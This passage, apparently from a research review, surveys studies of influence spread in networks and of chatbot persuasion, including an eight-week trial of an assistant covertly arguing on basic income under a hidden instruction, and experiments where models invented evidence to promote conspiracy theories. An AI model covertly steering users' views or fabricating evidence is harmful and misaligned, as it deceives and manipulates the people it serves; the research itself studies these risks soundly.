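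The answer depends on how influence spreads. In the independent cascade model, everyone who adopts gets one chance to persuade each contact who has not yet adopted. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that is fixed for that pair of people and does not depend on earlier attempts. New adopters try to persuade their own contacts in the next round, and the process stops when a round produces none. The spread of a starting group is the average number of adopters at the end.

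Finding the best group of *k* people is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large network. Kempe and colleagues studied a greedy method that first picks the person who would produce the largest spread alone, then the person who would add the most to that spread, and so on until it has *k* people.

The greedy method can miss the best answer. Suppose there is money for two of three candidates. Luis would reach persons 1, 2, 3 and 4, Marta would reach 1, 2 and 5, and Nora would reach 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method takes Luis first, because he reaches the most people, and then either of the others, who adds only one more. That pair reaches five people, but Marta and Nora together would have reached all six.

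It can never fall far short, however, because adding people to the starting group brings diminishing returns in the cascade model. We can settle every persuasion attempt in advance by tossing a weighted coin for each tie and keeping only the ties where the attempt would succeed. A person then adopts if a chain of these ties connects them to someone in the starting group. Adding another starter brings in only people the group does not already reach, and the larger the group, the fewer of those are left.

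The guarantee follows from this. Suppose the best group of *k* people would reach *B* people and the greedy group has reached *G* so far. Adding the entire best group would close the gap between *G* and *B*, so at least one of its *k* members would close at least 1/*k* of the gap alone. The greedy method picks whoever adds the most, so each pick also closes at least 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of *B*. That is 25 percent with two picks, and it rises towards about 37 percent (1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718) with more. The greedy group therefore always reaches at least 63 percent of *B*. In practice, a computer has to estimate each spread by simulating the cascade many times, which lowers the guarantee very slightly.

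Diminishing returns disappear when people have fixed adoption thresholds. In the circle of ten described earlier, winning over a second neighbour adds nine times as many adopters as winning over the first. Kempe and colleagues showed that with fixed thresholds, no fast method can guarantee any useful share of the best result, on the standard assumption that P does not equal NP. The 63 percent guarantee still holds if each person's threshold is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

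Real adoption may not follow the cascade model either, because the model treats each friend's influence as independent. In a nationwide experiment reported in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) encouraged either one or two of a person's friends to share a coupon for a mobile data product. They found that signals from two friends reinforced each other.

The greedy method also requires knowing every tie in the network and the probability of persuasion along each one. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) notes that collecting even the ties can be difficult, costly or impossible, and that most methods in this field assume they are already known. Friend nomination requires neither the ties nor the probabilities, which explains why health programmes use it even though it has no comparable guarantee.

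### Bots placed among cooperators

Seeding changes a few people, who then influence others. An operator could also add bots to the network and keep them there. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) worked out mathematically how many bots would best promote cooperation and checked the results by simulation.

In the model, simulated individuals repeatedly play a game with their neighbours. A cooperator accepts a loss to give each neighbour a larger benefit, and a defector takes the benefits and gives nothing. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are doing well, which favours defectors unless cooperators cluster together. The bots occupy random positions and never change. Neutral bots give nothing to anyone, while reciprocating bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

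The formulas of Fu and colleagues imply that, in a network where everyone has four neighbours and a cooperator gives up 2 points for every 7 the other player gains, cooperation becomes more common than defection once reciprocating bots fill about 5 percent of positions. Neutral bots can have the same effect at about 17 percent, by standing between cooperators and the defectors who would exploit them. In the simulations, cooperation peaked when bots filled roughly 40 to 50 percent of the network. Beyond that it declined, because the bots broke up clusters of cooperators and left defectors with fewer cooperators to copy.

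This result comes from software imitating other software. The bots do not argue with anyone, and real people do not simply copy whichever neighbour earned the most. A share of 40 percent would also be extraordinary in most human groups. The main analysis placed the bots at random, so it offers little guidance on whom to target. Fu and colleagues leave the choice of positions as an open problem, though some supplementary simulations put agents running on language models at the best-connected points. The warning that adding more bots can make an intended effect smaller still applies.

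### Notifications against invitations

The village programmes had to choose whom to visit because every visit cost money. Online, a company can let all its users spread a product. *Creating Social Contagion Through Viral Product Design* (Aral and Walker, 2011) tested two ways to do this with a free Facebook application for sharing opinions about films. Aral and Walker recruited 9,687 users through advertisements and tracked for 44 days which of the users' 1.4 million friends installed it.

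Each new user received one of three versions of the app at random. In one version, rating a film or writing a review automatically sent a short notification to a random selection of the user's friends. Another version did the same and also let users send personal invitations to friends of their choice. The control version had neither feature and went to only 5 percent of users, because the developer feared a larger control group would slow the app's growth.

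Friends of users with notifications installed the application at 3.46 times the rate of friends of control users. When users had both notifications and invitations, the rate was 4.44 times that of the control group. Aral and Walker say invitations added 98 percent, but that is a percentage of the control group's rate. Compared with notifications alone, invitations raised the rate by about 28 percent.

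An invitation was about ten times as likely as a notification to lead to an installation. Users sent 160 invitations, and 16 (10%) led directly to an installation. They sent 69,980 notifications, and 666 (about 1%) led to an installation. Notifications still produced over 40 times as many installations in total, because they required no effort. Users who could send invitations sent fewer than one for every 29 users.

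Some of the invitations' advantage per message may come from who received them. Users presumably invited the friends most likely to be interested in films, while the software picked notification recipients at random. The experiment randomised which features each user had, so it reliably measures the effect of the features. It cannot separate how persuasive an invitation was from how well the user chose its recipient.

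The multiples are also less precise than they appear. The 405 users in the control group had about 0.01 adopting friends each, or only a handful of people in total, so a few more installations among their friends would have lowered both multiples considerably. There is little doubt that the features worked, though, given how many friends installed the application by clicking on a message.

Even the most effective version was far from spreading by itself, since its users had an average of 0.10 friends who adopted. If those friends recruited others at the same rate, the *m* in the multiplier formula would be 0.1, and all later rounds together would add about 11 percent to the number of users recruited through advertising. Users whose friends had joined also used the application more, so some of the benefit to the company may have come from keeping existing users.

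### What a chatbot's operator would need

Friend nomination would be the easiest of these methods for a chatbot to copy. People who ask a chatbot for advice often mention a partner, a colleague or a friend, so their conversations may show who matters to them without a direct question. But a chatbot usually has no way to approach that person, who may not use it at all, whereas the Honduran health workers could visit the friend at home.

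Influence maximisation would require a map of who knows whom and the probability that each person would persuade each of their contacts. A company that runs only a chatbot mostly sees its users one at a time. But Meta offers its assistant, Meta AI, inside the social networks it owns, and Facebook's records of who interacts with whom were good enough to identify close friends in the voting experiments. The probabilities would be much harder to obtain. Even with millions of users, the 2010 experiment could only just detect the average effect of a close friend on turnout, and the greedy method needs a separate probability for every friendship.

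At least one major assistant already has a feature that brings in users' friends. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT, which people join through a link that a user sends them. This link is like the personal invitations in the film experiment. It is likely to be persuasive but rare, because the user has to decide to send it. An automatic message telling friends what a user had discussed with the chatbot would be like the experiment's notifications. It would probably reach many more people, but users would have much more reason to object to it than to a notice about a film review.

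An invitation spreads the product and can indirectly spread an opinion. A friend who joins starts talking to the same chatbot, which can then influence both people directly.

These studies bear on what an operator could do. In the village trials people passed on health advice, and with the film application they passed on a free program. None of the studies tested an assistant that used its users' contacts to spread an opinion.

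## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

A chatbot normally has to influence its users before it can influence people who never use it. Researchers have mostly measured influence on users through overt persuasion, paying people to discuss an assigned issue with a chatbot that tries to change their view. In covert persuasion, a chatbot adds arguments to ordinary conversations without telling the user.

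In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a so-called "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite the incident as an example of what many people fear, because a company can change its chatbot's instructions for millions of users at once. Grok's insertions were blatant, but Velez and colleagues tested how much a subtler chatbot could shift users' political views over two months.

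### What one overt conversation can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat. Agreement rose by 8.3 points more than in a control group when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points more when they were told to supply facts and evidence. Giving the models personal details about the user added less than half a point. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

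In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then found that newer models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, four of them world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

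A conversation can also lead people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second study, giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but was the worst for getting signatures. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed, but the reversal for factual arguments appeared in both studies to differing degrees.

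Attitudes changed mainly among participants who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. A chatbot could therefore prompt users to set a visible example, such as by signing a petition or donating, without changing their minds.

### An ordinary assistant with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search, file uploads and voice, so that people could use it much as they would ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences.

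For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do everyday tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. This period addressed one weakness of survey experiments, in which participants usually use an unfamiliar chatbot only once.

In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. The covert group of 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The control group of 1,106 used the same assistant without the instruction. The overt group of 632 also used the assistant without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks.

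Velez and colleagues chose basic income because covert persuasion had a good chance of working on this topic. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by their products. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has studied the effects of basic income.

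The assistant had a hidden instruction to bring up basic income only when a conversation touched on something like taxes or poverty, and at most once per conversation. It was to explain what basic income was and add one or two sentences for or against it. When the insertion came in the last paragraph of a reply, a second AI model checked whether it sounded forced, and the system deleted the paragraph if it did. Most participants favoured basic income at the start, so 903 people had an assistant that argued against it and 519 had one that argued for it.

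Participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but chose the topics themselves. In the final survey, they answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat, and answered the questions again. In this chat, the chatbot argued against the views of participants in the overt group, while everyone else talked about autumn.

This design allowed two comparisons. Answers given before the final chat showed the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income, because neither of the other groups had yet been exposed to any. Those given afterwards showed the effect of one overtly persuasive conversation, compared with a chat about autumn.

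### One conversation against eight weeks

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations) towards the side the assistant argued, while one overt conversation moved them 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations).

| Treatment | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Eight covert weeks, everyone in the group | 0.034 | about 0 to 0.069 |
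| Eight covert weeks, adjusted for who met the argument | 0.068 | 0 to 0.136 |
| Hidden instruction on a topic the researchers assigned | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

To make the results concrete, Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote on a ballot proposal. The overt conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, and the covert treatment shifted it by 1 point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

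The covert treatment may not have changed attitudes at all. The result was statistically significant in the preregistered one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction, but it would be borderline in an ordinary two-sided test. None of the seven weekly surveys during the treatment detected an effect. The evidence that any effect was small is much stronger, because even the top of the confidence interval is less than a fifth of the overt effect.

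The tenfold difference partly reflects when people answered. The overt group answered within minutes of hearing the argument, whereas people in the covert group might have last heard it weeks earlier. Among respondents whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099. An effect that fades with time would produce this pattern, but these respondents may also have differed in other ways, because being in this group depended on what they chose to talk about.

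Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so they did not measure how much of the overt effect lasted. If it faded as GPT-4o's effect did in the 2025 experiments, between 0.13 and 0.15 would have remained after a month, still about four times the covert effect.

### Few openings, and little effect when they came

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. People must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to talk. To test reception without that guarantee, Chen and colleagues ran an ad on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, only 73 wrote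 at least two messages.

A company whose chatbot people already use does not have to recruit them, but it still has to wait for a conversation where its subject fits. Participants in the covert group averaged about 65 conversations each, and 40 percent of them never had one in which the assistant mentioned basic income. The assistant raised the topic in about 3.4 percent of conversations.

After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home screen. Over the remaining three weeks, that share rose to 60 percent. Velez and colleagues estimate that without these changes, reaching that many people would have taken 11 more weeks.

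Even when the assistant mentioned basic income, it did not always argue the side it had been given. When it was supposed to oppose the policy, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. By the researchers' stricter count, only 44 percent of the covert group had a conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side.

A chatbot would have even fewer chances to argue covertly about most political topics. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 percent. The war in Iran accounted for 0.7 percent, immigration for 0.3 percent and abortion for 0.04 percent.

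If the hidden instruction had a smaller effect only because the chatbot lacked openings to argue, people who did meet the argument should have moved about as much as those in the overt group. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who met the argument by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues therefore made a standard adjustment, dividing the average effect by 0.51. This gives 0.068 standard deviations for people who met the argument because of the instruction, which is about twice the original estimate but less than a fifth of the overt effect. The calculation assumes that the instruction could affect attitudes only by exposing people to the argument.

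The covert argument was much shorter than the overt one. In a typical covert conversation about basic income, the sentences that named the policy came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People who encountered the covert argument did so in an average of 2.7 conversations, so they may have read around 150 words of it over several weeks. The overt chat was entirely about the argument, and the chatbot could answer objections as they arose.

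More frequent exposure did not seem to strengthen the covert effect. The researchers used participants' conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to persuade them. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the covert effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because even the top third had few persuasive conversations and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit.

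Secrecy alone does not explain the small effect. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They secretly instructed it to stress the mental health benefits to a random half of participants, and it gave the other half a balanced account. The first group's attitudes to social media were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable than the second group's. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had nearly disappeared after nine weeks.

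The July test was not preregistered and concerned a different topic, but it suggests that a hidden instruction can have a noticeable effect when users spend a conversation on the subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would need overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect. Their results leave open the possibility that a company could also have one covertly, by suggesting the topic on its home screen. In the experiment, the news story and suggested topics greatly increased the number of people the argument reached, and they looked the same to participants whether or not the assistant had a hidden instruction.

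### Less willing to recommend it to a friend

Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 higher on seeming biased. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing both to recommend it to a friend and to keep using it.

These differences are small, each about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and were barely statistically significant. The researchers added the questions late in the experiment and treated the results as exploratory. Trust in the assistant and the number of messages sent did not differ detectably between the groups. The ratings therefore suggest some discontent but do not show that users would leave. Participants were also paid for their conversations, which would have kept some of them using an assistant they disliked.

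Users' willingness to recommend a chatbot affects how it spreads by word of mouth. Users who are covertly persuaded might send fewer personal invitations like those in the film application experiment, so the chatbot would reach fewer of their friends directly. But users can still repeat its arguments to friends without recommending the chatbot, or even remembering where the arguments came from.

The recommendation question was the closest the study came to testing whether users pass the chatbot's influence on to their contacts. Neither the main experiment nor the additional tests in the appendices measured any effect on those contacts. Velez and colleagues did not survey friends or relatives, and they do not report whether participants discussed basic income with anyone.

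A follow-up of participants' contacts would have had little chance of finding an effect. With the invented values used earlier to illustrate the multiplier, each contact moves by 6 percent of the direct effect. For covert persuasion, that is 0.002 standard deviations. A simple experiment would need nearly four million contacts per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift that small, compared with about 34,000 per group for the overt conversation. People may pass arguments on more or less often than these values assume, but overt persuasion is clearly the better place to start looking for spillover.

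### Do survey experiments exaggerate the danger?

Before these results appeared, several writers had argued that the difficult part of persuasion is getting people to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can change minds in experiments but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places AI's overall ability to persuade somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional persuader. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of how people in the United States and Britain judge AI campaigning, warns that negative views of it could limit how many people it reaches.

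Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in the US midterm elections of November 2026. One campaign that sent voters text messages from AI chatbots reported that 1.7 percent replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. An hour is a demanding standard, since the median conversation in the contest between AI and human persuaders lasted 14 minutes. But more than 98 percent of the voters never replied, so they saw at most an opening message.

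Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because an advertisement cannot respond to a voter as a chatbot can, and polls miss by several points for many reasons, any of which could hide a shift of one or two points. An election result also has no control group, so nobody could detect an effect as small as that of Facebook's voting message.

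Estimates of the cost of AI persuasion are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues calculated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot and $100 for conventional video advertisements. They assumed that a chatbot would be as effective in a real campaign as in their surveys, while an advertisement would keep only 1 percent of its effect. The median estimate from the experts they consulted was 14 percent. At that rate, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than the chatbot.

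The field experiment is better evidence than any of these because the researchers randomly assigned the hidden instruction and counted how often the argument reached people. It is strong evidence that survey experiments exaggerate the effect of a chatbot that waits for users to raise a subject. Some features of the design probably made persuasion easier than in ordinary use. The researchers picked an issue on which few people had firm opinions, paid participants to keep talking, and steered them towards economic subjects.

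Other features of the experiment could have led it to underestimate how persuasive chatbots can be. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, though a determined company could. Participants had used the assistant for only a month before the arguments began. They had also agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive information, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent makes chatbots less persuasive. Linch adds that practical and ethical limits may keep experiments from bringing out everything AI models can do.

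A company could also promote a general political outlook across many subjects, which would give it far more chances to influence users than promoting a single policy. Velez and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that such a change would be easier to catch. Outside auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for a shift in its answers. This works only if somebody runs the tests, and the experiment gives only limited reason to expect users to notice on their own, since participants' trust in the assistant stayed the same.

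Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election, and a company could reach all of a popular chatbot's users with one change to its instructions. But in an Anthropic analysis that they cite, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting. The people who do raise politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

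The experiment tested only whether a chatbot could move people away from what they already believed. The petition studies suggest that getting sympathetic people to act may be easier. A company that wanted a policy to pass could have its chatbot remind supporters to sign a petition or vote. Like the arguments about basic income, these reminders would need openings in the conversation, but a sentence or two might be enough.

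## What people pass on after a chatbot has changed their mind

The covert persuasion trial followed only the people who used the assistant. A chatbot's argument can influence anyone else only if a user brings it up and conveys enough of it to affect the listener. In the multiplier formula, *q* is the probability that a user passes a point on, and *r* is the fraction of the effect that remains after the retelling. The experiments in this section concern the link from user to contact. Some measured what people said or were willing to say, and others measured the effect on people who heard or read it.

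### What survives a retelling

Researchers studied this kind of indirect influence with television before they studied it with chatbots. In *No Need to Watch* (2018), Druckman, Levendusky and McLain tested whether partisan news programmes can influence people who never watch them. Some participants watched partisan coverage of an issue and then discussed it with others who had not. The discussion changed the non-viewers' opinions, and the effect depended on whether the group was mixed or made up only of fellow partisans. The researchers concluded that studies of viewers alone may have greatly underestimated the influence of partisan television.

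The experiment shows that the second link can work, but the researchers arranged the discussions. In everyday life, a viewer might talk about something else.

A listener may also get a much less informative version of the original. *Through the Grapevine* (Carlson, 2019) describes an experiment modelled on the game of telephone, which traced information from official reports to news outlets and then to other people. In a second experiment, a nationally representative sample of Americans was randomly assigned to read either a news article or a message about it written by a participant in the first. Those who read the message learned significantly less, unless its writer was both knowledgeable and politically like-minded. In that case, they learned the same facts as readers of the article but judged those facts differently.

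Further retellings lose more information. Carlson's *Modeling political information transmission as a game of telephone* reports an earlier online experiment in which the amount of political information shrank as people passed it along chains.

People also introduce errors when they pass information on, and their contacts may believe those errors even when they can see the correct facts. Anspach and Carlson (2020), in *What to Believe*, found that comments on Twitter and Facebook regularly misrepresented the news articles they linked to. They then showed people a full article, a Facebook-style preview of it, or the same preview with a misleading comment attached. People who saw the comment tended to repeat its false information rather than the correct information in the preview.

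Losing detail in retelling is a particular problem for chatbots' arguments, because chatbots persuade largely by supplying many facts. In the most recent of the conspiracy experiments described below, the models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation and the participants about 120. A user who tells someone else about such a conversation will probably reduce it to a few sentences. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model limited to human length and speed did no better than practised human debaters, so a chatbot's argument may lose its advantage over ordinary arguments once a person retells it.

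A message can still persuade people after it has lost facts in retelling. Carlson's later book, also called *Through the Grapevine*, describes information becoming sparser, more biased and less accurate as it passes between people, but also more mobilizing. About a third of Americans learn about politics mainly from their peers. A friend who says only "I've changed my mind about basic income" gives no evidence, but someone who respects that friend's judgement may still take the remark seriously. Carlson's experiments are therefore better evidence about how much knowledge survives a retelling than about how much persuasion does.

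### Conspiracy theories, for and against

People pass on only what they are willing to say to others. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot's effect on people's private beliefs with what they would then post in public. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model. The researchers randomly instructed the model either to argue against the theory (debunking) or to promote it, which they call "bunking".

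The models could raise or lower belief by similar amounts. When allowed to invent evidence, OpenAI's standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when promoting a claim and lowered it by 12.9 when debunking one. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by just 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0.

The fourth experiment added social media posts. The researchers randomly assigned 1,272 participants to one of four models that were among the most capable at the time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each model had two possible instructions, which made eight groups of about 160 people on average. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence.

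Before the conversation, participants wrote a post about their theory as they naturally would if they were posting publicly, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Afterwards they wrote and rated a second post. Nobody published anything, because Costello and colleagues did not want to cause anyone to spread conspiracy theories.

The researchers then had five language models score each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), without indicating which conversation its writer had been given, and used the median score. One researcher also scored 150 posts by hand, and these scores matched the models' on which side a post took in 87 percent of cases.

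The main measure subtracted 50 from a post's stance score and multiplied the result by the likelihood that its writer would share it. A post that scored 80, from someone 60 percent likely to share it, counted as 30 × 0.6 = 18, and a post that scored 20 with the same likelihood counted as −18. A post its writer would never share counted as zero. To make the results easier to read, Costello and colleagues also counted the participants who "would share" a post on each side, meaning that the post leaned that way and its writer was more than 50 percent likely to share it.

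Debunking had a large effect on which posts participants would share. The proportion who would share a post supporting their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share a post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect on sharing, even where it had changed beliefs considerably.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried to | Change in belief (points out of 100) | Change in share who would post in favour (percentage points) |
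|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

Claude, Grok and Gemini mostly followed the instruction, and belief in the theories rose by 16 to 23 points. When told to debunk, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points, so the two instructions changed belief by about the same amount. But none of the three increases in posts supporting the theories was statistically significant. Posts against them became slightly less common after conversations with Claude (−5.5 points) and did not change detectably after conversations with Gemini or Grok.

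Promotion probably had some effect on what people would post. All three estimates were increases, and two only narrowly missed statistical significance. Combined, they suggest a rise of about 8 points (95 percent confidence interval roughly 2 to 14), about a third of the effect of debunking. Costello and colleagues also found a roughly threefold difference when they counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions. Across all conversations the ratio was 28 to 1, mainly because GPT-5.2 refused to promote the theories, which brought the average effect of promotion close to zero.

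GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it. It lowered belief in the theory by 14 points and supportive posts by 21. Claude raised belief by much more than 14 points, but raised supportive posts by only 9.

About half of debunking's effect on what people would post came from posts they would no longer share. A contact would see one fewer post in favour of the theory but would not learn any counterargument. That could still matter if the contact needs to hear a claim from several friends before believing it, because too few friends might still be sharing it.

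### Why people would not post what they had come to believe

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that might be false than about believing it. Earlier research found that most people don't want to share inaccurate content and that doing so can damage their reputation. The experiment did not test this explanation, but some of its results are relevant to it.

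Belief clearly wasn't the only thing that determined what people would post. The change in a person's belief correlated with the change in their weighted posting score at 0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking, so belief change accounted for only about 17 and 12 percent of the variation in posting, respectively.

Among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the model was supposed to argue, debunking also affected posts more than promotion did, by 9.7 points on the weighted score, which runs from −50 to 50 (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 14.2). Caution would explain this well. Someone who still half believes a theory after hearing the case against it knows how a sceptical friend could reply, and may decide to keep quiet.

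This comparison is less reliable than the main results because it sorts people by how they responded to the conversation, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The group may also include people whom GPT-5.2 talked out of a theory it had been told to promote. Their belief would have moved away from the assigned side and they would have become less willing to post in favour of the theory, which would widen the gap even if caution played no part.

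Participants' ratings in the first experiment are evidence against another possible explanation, that the arguments for the theories were less impressive. In that experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, people who heard the case for their theory rated the arguments higher than people who heard the case against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also reported learning more that was new to them (6.15 versus 5.14 out of 10). If people mainly shared whatever seemed new and convincing, promotion should have produced more posts than debunking.

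A more serious rival explanation is the distribution of the belief changes, which can differ even when the averages are equal. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more after debunking, compared with 7 percent after promotion, and the fourth experiment also produced more large changes after debunking. A few people who abandon a theory completely may change what they post more than many people who come to find it slightly more plausible.

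Participants' starting views could also matter, because they had picked theories they found partly credible. At least 24 percent of those in the debunking groups must have been willing to share a supportive post beforehand, because the proportion willing to do so fell by that much. Someone who was already willing to post in favour cannot count as a new supporter after promotion, even if they become more convinced. The weighted score partly avoids this problem because it registers stronger posts and greater willingness to share them, and it also showed a larger effect for debunking. The gap between belief and posting is therefore well supported, though its cause remains uncertain.

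An experiment could separate concern for reputation from a more general concern for accuracy by randomly varying who would read the post. Posting anonymously should shrink the gap if people fear embarrassment, but make little difference if they don't want to mislead others. It would also help to replace conspiracy theories with respectable but uncertain claims, which could still be wrong but would damage the user's reputation less.

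### From mock posts to ordinary conversation

Conspiracy theories carry a stigma that most political opinions do not. Someone who has come to support or oppose basic income can usually say so without seeming foolish. A chatbot's arguments for and against ordinary policies may therefore spread about equally well. The results apply best to claims that users would be embarrassed to defend.

A public post is also a demanding test of willingness to speak. Facebook's voting experiments found that effects on turnout spread most clearly between close friends, and people may tell a partner things they would never post under their own name. If fear of embarrassment explains the gap, it might be much smaller in private conversation, where much of a chatbot's influence would presumably spread.

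Costello and colleagues cite evidence that people's stated intentions to share are a reasonable guide to what they share on social media. But participants rated their posts within minutes of a conversation that typically lasted under ten minutes, and their enthusiasm might have faded before a suitable occasion to share arose. The experiment provides evidence about whether users would pass a claim on, but because none of their contacts read the posts, it doesn't show whether the claim would persuade anyone.

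As in the petition experiments described earlier, users' attitudes alone were a poor predictor of what they would do when others could see.

Even a small rise in sharing could cause lasting harm if the claims are false. Fact-checking software classified as false 41 percent of Claude's claims in support of the theories, 82 percent of Grok's and 89 percent of Gemini's. Costello and colleagues gave everyone who had heard the case for a theory a second conversation that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, a user might post about a theory before receiving such a correction, and friends who had read the post might not see the correction.

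### Talking to a person after talking to a chatbot

Users can also pass on a chatbot's influence through the way they talk to other people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The chatbot, which used the older model GPT-3.5, disagreed with everything some participants said, agreed with everything others said, and gave the rest one argument on each side.

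After five to ten rounds with the chatbot, participants saw a message saying that they would now talk to a real person. This person was a research assistant who did not know which chatbot the participant had used. The research assistant followed a script, disagreeing with the participant for about ten minutes and gradually moving towards a consensus.

Among users of the chatbot that always disagreed, 59 percent had changed their stated position by the end of the conversation, compared with 31 percent for the balanced chatbot and 33 percent for the one that always agreed. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Users also trusted the disagreeing chatbot least, at 4.56 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.49 for the balanced one.

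The order was different in the conversation with the research assistant. People who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49 percent of the exchanges that Song and colleagues analysed, compared with 39 percent after the balanced chatbot and 31 percent after the disagreeing one. Open disagreement was rare in all three groups, at 11 to 14 percent. The groups differed mainly in how often people avoided taking a side, with replies such as "that may be true". They did so in about 55 percent of exchanges after the disagreeing chatbot and 39 percent after the agreeing one.

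Song and colleagues think that users of the agreeing chatbot picked up its manner. Practice might also explain the results. People who had used the disagreeing chatbot had just heard objections to their view and tried to answer them, so the assistant's arguments may have impressed them less. Many had also just changed sides, and the assistant then argued against their new position. They may have answered vaguely because they could see merit in both positions.

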